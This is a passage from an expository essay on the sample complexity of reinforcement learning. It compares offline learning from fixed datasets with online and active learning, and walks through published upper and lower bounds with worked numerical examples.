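4. Repeat the third step until the estimates hardly change.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest estimate.

The update in the third step is

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') - b(s,a),\; 0 \right\}.$$

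The simplest penalty is about $1/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt{N_{s,a}}\big)$, where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of records of that action in that state. For an action with no records, the penalty is at least the largest possible value, so its estimate stays at zero. Penalties also lower the estimates of earlier actions, so even an action that occurs often in the data gets a low estimate if it leads to states with few records.

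With high probability, the algorithm's final estimate is a lower bound on the true value of the policy it returns, so the user can partly check the policy before anyone tries it. If no policy can have a value above 100 and the estimate is 80, the returned policy is at most 20 short of the best. The algorithm doesn't need $C^{*}$ to run, and the user can't compute it, because it depends on what the still unknown optimal policy would do.

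### How many records it takes

The sharp bound for this setting comes from *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and Chen and colleagues give a full proof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a pessimistic learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value once it has

$$N \approx \frac{S\, C^{*}}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \varepsilon^2}$$

recorded transitions, where $S$ is the number of states. A simpler version of the argument shows where most of this comes from. As with the drugs, the loss is at most twice the penalty on the good policy's own actions, but now it adds up over the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$:

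$$V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^{*}(s)\, b\big(s,\pi^{*}(s)\big) \;\lesssim\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^{*}}{N}}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal one, and $d^{*}(s)$ is the share of its time that the optimal policy spends in state $s$. Each symbol in the data requirement has its own explanation:

- $C^{*}$ is there because an action that the good policy uses with frequency $d^{*}$ has at least about $N d^{*}/C^{*}$ records. If the coefficient doubles, the learner may have only half as many useful records.
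- $S$ is there because the learner has to divide its records among the states that the good policy visits. The worst case is a policy that spends equal time in all of them.
- $\varepsilon^2$ reflects the ordinary behaviour of averages. Halving the error takes four times as many records.
- The horizon counts more than once, because a wrong estimate at one step can affect all later reward, and the agent can make such errors at every step.

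Solving the simpler inequality for $N$ gives a bound that grows with the fourth power of the horizon, as does the offline bound in *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse reduces this to the third power by using a penalty that shrinks when an action's possible next states have similar values. This helps because the outcome of an episode can't be highly uncertain at every step.

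The number of actions doesn't appear in the formula, because the penalties on other actions dropped out of the argument. In a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C^{*} = 2$, the formula gives two million transitions for a tolerance of 1 out of a possible 10, while the full table of transition probabilities has ten million entries. A learner can therefore find a good policy from far too little data to model the whole environment.

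No offline method can do much better in general. Chen and colleagues prove that every such method has at least a one-in-four chance of missing the target on some problem of this kind if the dataset has fewer than a small constant times the same number of records.

The fairest comparison with online learning is for tasks with episodes of $H$ steps:

$$K_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{S\,C^{*}H^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad K_{\text{online}} \approx \frac{S\,A\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

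The offline formula differs from the online one only in having $C^{*}$ in place of the number of actions $A$. The online learner needs more episodes when there are more actions to try, and the offline learner needs more when the good policy is less like whoever produced the data. In the earlier example of 10-step episodes, the online learner needs about ten million episodes. The offline learner needs one million if the data come from an expert, ten million if $C^{*} = 10$, and a billion if $C^{*} = 1{,}000$. These guarantees cover the worst case, and a particular task can be much easier, as the lock is for the explorer.

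The formula can be too pessimistic when the data is evenly spread. If each of the 10,000 state-action pairs occurs equally often and the good policy spends all its time in one state, $C^{*}$ is 10,000, even though the learner has a fair sample of every pair. Chen and colleagues describe a refined coefficient that counts at most $1/S$ of the policy's time for any pair. In this example the refined coefficient is 10, the number of actions, and many of the bounds still hold when it replaces $C^{*}$.

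These theorems contradict the second claim in its strong sense, for any task that meets their conditions. If the data cover a good policy, the learner can learn it without interacting with the environment, and with expert data it may need fewer episodes than an online learner. The theorems don't contradict the first claim, because somebody had to produce the data. Their conditions are strict. The learner must see the full state, and the environment must not change between recording and use. The proof also treats the records as independent samples and assumes the learner knows the rewards, though Chen and colleagues say unknown rewards add only moderate difficulty.

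### From one task to many

General competence is harder to learn from a fixed dataset, because the data must cover at least one good policy for each task. The log of a single success fully covers the task of opening the lock. But if a new task rewards the agent for reaching the dead end after step seven, the same log doesn't contain the action that leads there.

As the range of tasks grows, the dataset must come closer to covering every policy rather than just one. Similarly, the theorem by Richens and colleagues about world models implies that to produce an agent close to optimal for every goal in their class, a dataset must contain enough information to estimate the environment's transition probabilities.

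Chen and colleagues mention research on reward-free exploration, in which an agent collects data before it knows the reward, so that it can later find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. One fixed dataset could then serve many tasks. Deliberate exploration, the subject of the third claim, still matters a great deal here, even if the agent that explores is not the one that learns from the data.

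### When no state occurs twice

So far the learner has kept a separate count for every state, which won't work for a robot with a camera. Even a 100 by 100 pixel image in black and white has $2^{10{,}000}$ possibilities, and the robot may never see the same image twice, so it has to generalise from one image to similar ones.

The usual method is to choose a family of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as those a given neural network can compute with different weights, and search it for a good value function. The theory then requires assumptions about $\mathcal{F}$ as well as the data. The two standard assumptions about $\mathcal{F}$ are realizability and Bellman completeness.

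Realizability means that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the optimal value function $Q^{*}$. Without it, the learner can't represent $Q^{*}$ exactly, even with unlimited data.

Bellman completeness is about the intermediate calculations. The learner works backwards from the end of the task and uses its estimate for one step to compute the target for the step before:

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big].$$

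Completeness means that if $f$ is in the family, $\mathcal{T}f$ is too. So even when the learner's estimate for the later step is wrong, the family still contains the correct target for the earlier one. Yin and colleagues use a stronger version, in which the family must contain the target for every bounded value function, even those outside it.

Completeness fails easily. Suppose a cart on a track has two actions, and the family represents each action's value as a straight line in the cart's position. The value of the better action then has a kink where the two lines cross, so the target for the previous step may not be a straight line. A larger family makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because each added function creates a new target that must also be in the family. Both conditions hold automatically for a table with a separate entry for every state and action.

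When completeness and coverage both hold, a large enough fixed dataset is sufficient to learn a good policy. The classic method is fitted Q-iteration. It works backwards from the last step, and at each step it chooses the function in $\mathcal{F}$ that best fits the targets in the data. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, and the learner has $n$ records for each of $H$ steps, the guarantee follows in three stages.

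First, completeness makes each step an ordinary regression problem whose correct answer is in the family. The average squared error on the recorded states is therefore about $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions. Second, coverage limits how much worse the error can be on the states that a policy visits. If the policy's coefficient is at most $C$, its average squared error is at most $C$ times as large. Third, the errors add up over the $H$ steps, so the learned policy falls short of the optimum by about $H\sqrt{C\log|\mathcal{F}|/n}$ at most. The learner therefore comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with about

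$$n \approx \frac{C\,H^2 \log|\mathcal{F}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

records per step. The number of states has disappeared, and the size of the family has taken its place. (For infinite families, theorists count how many functions they need to approximate all the others.)

The formula isn't a very useful guide in practice. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is about 11 million. With ten steps, $C = 10$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives roughly a trillion records per step. But it does show that a finite dataset can be enough for offline learning in environments where the learner never sees most of the states.

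The coefficient $C$ in this argument has to hold for two policies, the optimal one and the one the learner ends up with. Nobody knows in advance which policy the learner will end up with, so the usual assumption for fitted Q-iteration is that the data covers all policies. Pessimism can relax this requirement here too. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers have moved from assuming coverage of all policies to assuming coverage of a single good one, either by keeping the learned policy away from states that the data covers poorly or by using pessimistic estimates. Chen and colleagues describe one approach that considers all the models of the environment that fit the data and judges a policy by the model in which it does worst.

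These methods still need assumptions about the family of functions. If completeness fails, even data with good coverage may not be enough.

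## When does a fixed dataset fail although online learning succeeds?

In 2019 Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that concentrability and realizability together don't guarantee efficient offline learning in environments with very many states. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 then described tasks where an offline learner needs an enormous dataset but an online learner needs only a few attempts. These papers bear mostly on the weaker sense of the second claim, that the agent itself must interact during training, because they show that offline learning can require too much data.

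All three papers prove their results by constructing two environments that produce the same or nearly the same data but call for different decisions. A learner that can't tell which environment its data came from will do badly in at least one of them. The hospital with no records of drug B was a simple example with an obvious gap, whereas the data in these papers look good by some standard measure.

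### Small errors that grow at every step

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the learner knows $d$ numbers for every state and action, the features $\phi(s,a)$, and that the value of every policy is a weighted sum of these features. The learner then only has to find the weights. The paper also assumes that the data are spread as evenly as possible over the $d$ feature directions. If a task lasts one step, ordinary linear regression gives accurate values everywhere under these assumptions.

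For tasks with $H$ steps, they prove that a learner may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate the value of a policy even roughly. Take $d = 20$ and $H = 10$. At each step there are ten ordinary states and one special state, and the records cover only the ordinary ones. The special state's features are the sum of the ten ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by $\sqrt{10}$ to keep the length at 1. If that action is worth $v$ in each ordinary state, linearity makes the special state worth

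$$\frac{10\,v}{\sqrt{10}} = \sqrt{10}\;v \approx 3.2\,v.$$

The first action also leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next step, with no reward. So one step earlier, the same action is worth $3.2v$ and the special state is worth $10v$. Over ten steps, the factor grows to 100,000.

The agent starts in the special state. The value of this state is 1 if the average reward in the ordinary states at the last step is 0.00001, and 0 if that average is 0. Each recorded reward is either +1 or −1, so a learner using the fixed dataset needs about ten billion records to distinguish the two cases. An online learner would distinguish them from its first reward, because the special states give a nonzero reward in one case and zero in the other.

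Wang and colleagues extend the result from evaluating a policy to choosing one. In their version, the agent first chooses between taking a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and stopping, or entering the task above. To choose well, it has to know whether the task is worth 0 or 1.

However, this environment has only 110 states and two actions. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) points out that a dataset that covered the states evenly, rather than the features, would make such a problem easy. Wang and colleagues' dataset contains none of the special states where the agent spends all its time, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Their result therefore shows that how evenly a dataset covers the features is a poor guide to its quality in tasks with many steps, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen dataset can fail.

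### A region that only feedback can locate

Zanette asks what happens if somebody chooses the dataset as well as possible. The set-up has four stages:

1. An oracle, a helper with perfect knowledge of the problem class, studies all the environments in it. The oracle doesn't know which of them the learner will face.
2. The oracle lists the actions to test and the states in which to test them, or the policies to run. It can't revise the list once results come in.
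3. The learner receives the exact rewards and transition probabilities for everything on the list, as if somebody had repeated each test infinitely often.
4. The learner chooses a policy.

A learner can fail even on these terms, because the equation it uses to work out values can cancel itself. Suppose there is only one feature, so that an action's value is $\phi\theta$, where $\phi$ is known and $\theta$ is not. The discount factor is 0.9. An action with feature 0.9 leads to a state where the next action has feature 1. The Bellman equation states that an action's value equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

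$$0.9\,\theta = r + 0.9 \times 1 \times \theta.$$

The terms with $\theta$ cancel, which leaves $r = 0$, so the learner observes this reward whatever the value of $\theta$. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the observation was already exact.

Suppose the first action has feature 1 instead. The equation becomes $\theta = r + 0.9\,\theta$, so $r = 0.1\,\theta$, and a reward of 0.05 means that $\theta = 0.5$. Features have length at most 1 in this set-up, so the next action's discounted feature has length at most 0.9 and can't cancel a feature longer than that. With one feature, the oracle avoids the problem by listing an action with feature 1.

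With $d$ features, $\phi$ and $\theta$ are vectors, and cancellation can hide the part of $\theta$ that lies along some direction $w$. To learn about that part, the learner needs an action whose feature vector points close to $w$, within about 26 degrees when the discount factor is 0.9. Such actions form a small cap on the surface of a $d$-dimensional ball. Seven caps of this size can cover a circle, but in ten dimensions a cap and its mirror image together cover only about one part in 6,000 of the surface. The oracle chooses its list without access to $w$, so the list has to include an action in every possible cap.

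Zanette builds a decision problem from this. At the start, the agent can take a certain reward of 1/2 and stop, or it can choose an action $a$, a vector with no negative coordinates and a length of at most 1. After choosing $a$, it stays in the game with probability $\min(1, a \cdot w/\gamma)$ and can choose again. The game has two versions. In the first, actions inside the cap around $w$ give rewards, and playing $w$ repeatedly is worth 1 in total. In the second, no vector gives a reward. Outside the cap, both versions have zero rewards and the same transition probabilities, so a learner with no data from inside the cap can't know whether to take the certain 1/2.

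An online learner solves the game in $d+1$ trials. It first tries $d$ actions of length $\gamma$, one along each axis. The probability of staying in the game after the $i$-th action is the $i$-th coordinate of $w$, so after $d$ trials the learner knows where the cap is. It then plays $w$ once to see whether it gives a reward. An offline learner can work out $w$ in the same way if the oracle's list includes these $d$ actions, but it can't then play $w$ to check for the reward.

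Zanette summarises the size of the required dataset as roughly $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$, which is $10^{10}$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 10$. This is only a loose approximation, and the paper's exact formula gives much smaller numbers. For $d = 10$:

| Number of tests | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rough formula | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Exact lower bound for estimating a policy's value | about 6,000 | about 170 million |
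| Exact lower bound for the decision problem above | about 6 | about 170,000 |
| Online learner in the same decision problem | 11 | 11 |

The bound for the decision problem is lower because that problem excludes negative coordinates, which leaves only $1/2^d$ of the ball. With ten features and a discount factor of 0.9, Zanette's theorem therefore does not prove an advantage for the online learner in this problem. The proven advantage becomes large with a longer horizon or more features. With 100 features and the same discount factor, the bound is about 4.5 million tests, compared with 101 for the online learner.

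The cancellation also depends on the task having no fixed end. In a task with exactly $H$ steps, the last step has no later value to cancel its reward, so a learner with exact feedback can work backwards from there with $dH$ tests. Wang and colleagues' example has a fixed end but needs noisy rewards, so it too becomes easy under the exact feedback that Zanette allows.

### Records of situations that never arise

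Neither of these papers settled Chen and Jiang's conjecture, because concentrability fails in both. In Zanette's problem class, no dataset could satisfy it. Dylan Foster (not Wang's coauthor Dean Foster), Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner is given data with a concentrability coefficient of at most 16 and two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. It still needs more data as the number of states grows.

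Their environment works like a game show. A contestant can take 37.5 cents or open a box. The boxes come from a huge warehouse, and each is either live or dead, but they all look alike except for their serial numbers. Contestants only ever get live boxes. There are two versions of the show:

- In version 1, half the boxes in the warehouse are live. A live box holds a dollar with probability 1/4, and a dead box holds a blue ticket with probability 3/4.
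- In version 2, a quarter of the boxes are live. A live box holds a dollar with probability 1/2, and a dead box holds a blue ticket with probability 1/2.

Otherwise the box is empty. A contestant's box is worth 25 cents on average in version 1 and 50 cents in version 2, so the contestant should take the cash in version 1 and the box in version 2.

The dataset comes from somebody who opened boxes from all over the warehouse. In both versions, one in eight of these boxes held a dollar, three in eight held a ticket, and half were empty, so the totals can't show which version it is. The dataset also doesn't show what a ticket is worth. (It is worth 33 cents in version 1 and a dollar in version 2, which gives live and dead boxes the same average value. The two candidate value functions therefore provide no clue to which boxes are live.)

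The learner could make progress if the same box appeared twice. The show refills each box at random after it has been opened. A box that once held a dollar must therefore be live, and its later contents would indicate how often live boxes pay. But in a small sample from a huge warehouse, hardly any box appears twice. Foster and colleagues prove that with $S$ states every learner needs at least about $S^{1/3}$ records. If the states were the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible images from a small black-and-white camera, the learner would need more than $10^{1{,}000}$ records.

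If an online learner opens the box in 100 games and counts the dollars, it identifies the right version more than 99% of the time, however large the warehouse is. The gap between offline and online learning can therefore be arbitrarily large.

Foster and colleagues call the problem over-coverage. The dataset contains everything that could happen to a contestant, but it also includes situations that never happen to one, and the learner can't tell them apart. Because this seems an odd way to collect data, they also prove a version in which all the data come from policies that somebody could run. This version replaces the ticket with more layers of boxes, so a contestant could reach the revealing outcome but almost never does.

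That second bound is weaker. It is roughly the smallest of $S^{1/3}$, $2^{C/32}$ and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, where $C$ is the limit on the concentrability coefficient. The theorem requires $C$ to be at least 64. At 64, $2^{C/32}$ is 4, and it doesn't reach a million until $C$ is about 640. So with more natural data, the proof mainly shows that learning is hard when coverage is already poor.

### Which assumptions remove the gap

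The game show becomes easy for an offline learner under any one of three stronger assumptions. If the dataset showed what tickets are worth, the learner would know the version at once. In general, this assumption requires good coverage of every state that can follow a recorded state, even states that no policy would reach. If each action always had the same result, an existing algorithm would learn efficiently from data with good concentrability. Completeness, which the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration assumes, would also be enough, but it fails here because the family of functions would need a separate member for every possible set of live boxes.

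The most practical change is to record whole episodes instead of separate transitions. Every box in such a record would come from a real game and so would be live. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) proves that this works in general if concentrability holds and every policy's value is linear in $d$ known features. The method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters and adds up the rewards along the way, which is only straightforward if the records are consecutive. Skipping these states leaves an environment with a simpler structure that the learner can estimate well.

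The number of episodes they need is about

$$n \approx \frac{C^4 H^7 d^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This number of episodes doesn't depend on the number of states and isn't exponential in any parameter. But if $C$, $H$ and $d$ are all 10 and the tolerance is 1 out of a possible 10, it comes to $10^{15}$, even without constants and logarithms. A better proof might reduce that number. Tkachuk and colleagues also leave open whether such a method could run in a reasonable time.

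Whole episodes don't help as much when the learner's family of functions is guaranteed to include only the value of the one policy it has to evaluate. Under this assumption, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if one policy produced all the episodes and the concentrability coefficient grows only as $H^3$.

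Their explanation is that in a huge environment the learner sees each state at most once. If every candidate function gives two states the same value, the learner has to lump them together because it can't tell them apart. The lumped version of the environment can have very poor coverage even when the original has good coverage. Jia and colleagues show that coverage of the lumped version determines how much data the learner needs in the worst case.

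*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) settles an open question by proving that completeness plus coverage of a single optimal policy is not enough for learning from a fixed dataset. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to room B, where the dataset shows that a certain button gives a reward. The other leads to room A, where one of two other buttons gives a reward, but the dataset contains no instance of either being pressed.

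The agent should go to room B, but the doors open onto a very large number of corridors. The records rarely show the same corridor twice, so the learner can't trace which door leads to which room. The correct door does give a slightly higher immediate reward, by $\Delta$ on average. For a fixed tolerance, the learner needs on the order of $\sqrt{S}$ or $1/\Delta^2$ records, whichever is smaller. Even after narrowing the possible value functions to four, it can't tell which policy is safe. In a version with longer episodes, recording whole episodes doesn't remove the difficulty either.

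The same paper also gives sufficient conditions for learning from such data. One, combined with completeness, is that the best action in each state beats the second best by a clear margin. In the example with two doors, this margin is $\Delta$, and $1/\Delta^2$ is only 100 when $\Delta = 0.1$. Another condition is that the learner is penalized for departing from a given reference policy. These results include the first guarantee beyond small tables for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm.

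### Tasks where online learning fails

Online learning also has exponential lower bounds. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) considers an agent that has to enter a hidden string of $H$ binary digits and gets a reward only if the whole string is right. Unlike in the lock with dead ends, the agent can't tell where it made a mistake. After $n$ episodes, any online learner has an expected shortfall of at least $1 - (n+1)/2^H$ on some string. With 30 digits and a million episodes, that is above 0.999. An offline learner can succeed with one recorded success, as with the lock.

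The kind of feedback an agent gets matters, as well as whether it can choose its actions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents that see a reward after every step with agents that see only the total at the end of an episode. If the environment has good coverability, the two do almost equally well. Without it, some problems are manageable with step-by-step rewards but require exponentially many episodes in the dimension when the agent sees only the total. Which protocol needs less data therefore depends on the task, and a lower bound for one doesn't show that the other is better in general.

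### Whether real tasks resemble the constructions

Zanette argues that the lower bounds also apply to more realistic conditions, because real observations are noisy and models are never exactly right, which makes learning harder. Neural networks can also represent linear functions, so a neural network might be used on problems with linear values. This is correct about the worst case. If a class of problems contains one that no offline learner can solve, any larger class contains it too. But it doesn't follow that the larger class contains many such problems, or that a warehouse robot or a hospital would ever encounter one.

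Such cases may be rare, because the constructions depend on exact coincidences. In the game show, both versions must have the same totals of dollars, tickets and empty boxes. Suppose instead that 12.5% of all boxes held a dollar in version 1 and 13.5% in version 2. A learner that knew these figures could tell the versions apart from about 20,000 records with an error rate of a few percent, however large the warehouse was. Similarly, in Zanette's decision problem, the rewards outside the cap must be identical in both versions. Because the learner gets exact feedback, a difference of any size on a tested action would reveal which version it faces.

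However, the general pattern in Zanette's problem also arises without an adversary. A programmer looking for a bug chooses each test based on the result of the last one, and a list of tests written in advance would have to be much longer. The theorem shows that the difference can be exponential. These three papers contain only proofs, so they don't address the empirical question of whether it is exponential in debugging or any other real task.

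Yin and colleagues distinguish worst-case bounds, which cover the hardest problem in a class, from instance-dependent bounds, which vary with the specific problem. Only an instance-dependent bound could show that a particular real task is hard to learn offline, and applying one would require measurements of that task.

The three lower bounds also differ in what they imply about adaptivity. In the examples of Wang and Foster, data collection doesn't have to adapt to earlier results. Someone could plan in advance to run each relevant policy 100 times from the starting state, record the results and give them to an offline learner, which would then succeed. The datasets in those examples fail because of where their data were collected.

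Only Zanette proves that somebody has to react to results, and it needn't be the learner, because another agent could run the $d+1$ trials and hand over the log. The online learner's method is also a fixed rule: try each axis, calculate $w$, then play $w$. An agent with frozen weights could follow it, like the agent in the five-variable experiment. Zanette's result therefore supports the need for exploration that responds to feedback, but not the fourth claim, that weights must keep changing after deployment.

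A learner may also need to revise its plan only a few times. Zanette's problem needs two rounds, one with $d$ tests and one with a single test. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies learners that test in batches and can revise their plans only between them. For some problems with linear values, the number of batches must grow at least in proportion to $\log\log d$ to keep the total number of tests manageable, so one revision may not be enough. But $\log\log d$ grows so slowly that, with base-2 logarithms, it is still below 5 for a million features. Yin and colleagues recommend such low-adaptive exploration as a middle ground between offline and online learning. It would suit a hospital that can revise its trial protocol a few times but can't redesign it after every patient.

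## How much data does an agent save by choosing what to observe?

A learner that chooses each observation based on earlier ones sometimes needs exponentially less data. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature below which a glue holds and above which it fails. The possible temperatures are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each test gives one label, "holds" or "fails".

If the engineer tests 1,000 random temperatures, the two results on either side of the boundary are about 0.002 apart on average, so a guess halfway between them is off by at most about 0.001. Alternatively, the engineer can test the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeat. Ten such tests narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width.

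Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ random labels but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones. For an error of one in a million, that means about a million random labels or 20 chosen ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls this the canonical example of the advantage of active learning, the branch of statistics in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled.

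Nearly all of this saving comes from reacting to results. If the engineer had to choose all the temperatures in advance, the best list would have 999 evenly spaced tests. As with the lock, though, anyone who reads the log of the ten tests can do just as well.

### When the saving shrinks

Now suppose the glue fails only inside a narrow band of temperatures, one thousandth of the range wide. If the band could be in any of 1,000 non-overlapping places, each test in which the glue holds rules out only one of them. The engineer has to try about 500 places on average, whatever the order.

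*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) uses this example to show that the exponential saving can vanish. The saving returns if the band is wide. When the band covers a fifth of the range, about five random tests will hit it, and two binary searches of about ten tests each then find its edges, for a total of about 25. The agent therefore needs tests both to find a first example of the rarer label and to locate the edges, and only the second step always takes few tests.

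Dasgupta measures the difficulty by a splitting index $\rho$, which is roughly the share of the remaining disagreements between candidate rules that a good test is certain to settle. A learner may need at least $1/\rho$ labels, and some learner needs only about $d/\rho$, where $d$ measures how rich the family of rules is. The index is $1/2$ for the simple boundary but only $\varepsilon$ for the narrow bands, so choosing what to observe brings no improvement for the bands.

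Dasgupta finds the same problem with straight lines that divide points in a plane as with narrow bands. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, note that most of the families that interest theorists seem to be like the bands, at least in the worst case. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), which studies flat boundaries in many dimensions with some wrong labels, also shows that finding a rare label can take many queries. If the rarer label has a share $p$ of the data, the learner needs at least about $1/p$ or $1/\varepsilon$ queries, whichever is smaller.

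A learner can sometimes avoid this problem by first testing points other than the ones it wants to know about. In another of Dasgupta's examples, most of the data lie on one ring, and the boundary cuts off only a tiny slice of it. A few points lie on a second ring, which the same boundary cuts exactly in half. The learner can easily do a binary search on the second ring, and the result shows where to look for the slice on the first. However, it may need a huge pool of unlabelled examples to find any points on the second ring.

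In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2012) proves a more favourable result for learners who want very high accuracy. Without noise, any passive learning method for a family of limited richness can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. This is consistent with Dasgupta's bad case, which arises because the band gets narrower as the required error gets smaller. If the band instead has a fixed width of 0.01, the engineer needs about 100 tests to find it, then only a couple more for each further halving of the error.

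### Wrong answers

Noise can also make binary search fail, because one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half. If 10% of tests give the wrong answer, a search of ten steps has a 65% chance of at least one mistake. Repeating each test five times and taking the majority answer reduces this chance to about 8% and brings the total to 50 tests, which is still far fewer than 1,000.

The remedy takes many more tests if the answers become less reliable near the boundary, where most of a binary search's tests fall. If a test there is right only 51% of the time, the engineer must repeat it nearly 7,000 times for the majority answer to be right 95% of the time.

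Noise can also mean that no rule in the family fits the data perfectly. Let $\eta$ be the error rate of the best available rule. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proves that every family benefits from active learning in this situation, which had been an open question for two decades. The leading terms are about

$$\frac{\eta\, d}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ labels for passive learning,} \qquad \frac{\eta^2 d}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for active learning,}$$

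where $\varepsilon$ is now the tolerated error beyond $\eta$. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the active learner needs about a twentieth as many labels, leaving out constants. But halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both numbers, so the saving is a fixed factor and no longer exponential.

In practice the gains can be smaller still. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared ways of training deep networks with few labels. Choosing which examples to label improved results by only 1–4% over random choice. Making altered copies of the labelled examples, or also learning from the unlabelled ones, improved them by up to 60%. Active learning still helped when added to these methods, and Werner and colleagues recommend it as the last step. These results are for classification from a ready-made pool of examples, where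 random choice already gives decent coverage, and an agent that has to act may not have such a pool.

### Exploration in the worst case

The engineer can set the oven to any temperature at any time, but an agent has to reach a state before learning about it.

The online requirement of about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes grows in proportion to the number of states $S$, which can itself grow exponentially with the length of the task. The agent that had to enter a hidden string of 30 binary digits faced about a billion possible final states, one for each string, and each failed episode ruled out only one of them. Similarly, each test for the narrow band ruled out only one position.

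In the lock with recognisable dead ends, by contrast, a single failure can rule out half or more of the remaining codes. Even a clever agent can explore with few trials only if the environment is structured so that results eliminate many possibilities at once.

### Exploring once for many goals

Reward-free exploration lets an agent use one dataset for many goals. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) measures how much data this requires by the number $K$ of exploration episodes, in which the agent sees states and actions but no rewards.

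While exploring, the agent can give itself a high reward for actions whose results are still uncertain. It plans a route to these actions, tries them, and updates its uncertainty. As it learns about one part of the environment, the reward for going there falls and other parts become more attractive.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, with high probability, one dataset is enough for arbitrarily many later goals if it contains about

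$$K \approx \frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. (The full bound has another term with $S^4$, which is negligible only when $\varepsilon$ is very small.) Somebody can even choose each new goal after seeing how the agent did on the last.

The requirement for all goals differs from the requirement for a single goal mainly by an extra factor of $S$, because the agent has to learn where every action leads from every state, and the table of these probabilities has $S^2A$ entries. The extra factor is unavoidable in general, since *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a lower bound of order $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. With 1,000 states, exploring for all goals therefore takes roughly as much data as exploring separately for 1,000 of them, if we ignore the horizon. An agent with only three goals would need less data if it explored for each one separately.

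Exploration can also help with situations the designers didn't plan for. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on a grid of 25 squares. In training, an agent always started in the bottom left corner and had to reach the bottom right. In the test, it started in the top left.

One kind of agent usually took the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. The other added a bonus for actions it had rarely tried:

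$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ counts all steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. After 1,000 episodes, both kinds had learned the training task perfectly. In the test, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route over 100 runs, while the other did worse and varied widely.

The second agent had learned the bottom row well and had little reason to visit the top. Both agents kept a separate entry for each square and action, so the difference can't be due to how a neural network generalises.

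Jiang and colleagues then built a version for neural networks. It trains several value predictors and steers the agent towards actions they disagree about, since disagreement suggests that more data would help. It achieved the best results at the time on Procgen and Crafter, two sets of games in which a program generates new levels. This supports a practical form of the third claim, that agents should explore deliberately. It doesn't show that the learner must do the exploring itself, because the experiments compared ways of exploring and didn't test a learner that received somebody else's data.

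### How many rounds of feedback

A learner that can revise its plan only a few times may still save a lot of data, as the glue shows. To narrow the boundary to one thousandth of the range, the engineer needs:

| Rounds of testing | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

An agent gets most of the data saving from adjusting its tests once, after seeing the first results. If tests are cheap but each round takes a month, two rounds may be best.

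Yin and colleagues describe similar results for reinforcement learning. One method, LARFE, does reward-free exploration of a task with $H$ steps in $2H$ rounds, or 20 rounds for a ten-step task. It needs about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same leading term as for the method that can adapt after every episode. The number of rounds depends on the length of the task because the agent explores one step at a time. It can't plan a reliable route to the states at step five until it knows where the actions at step four lead.

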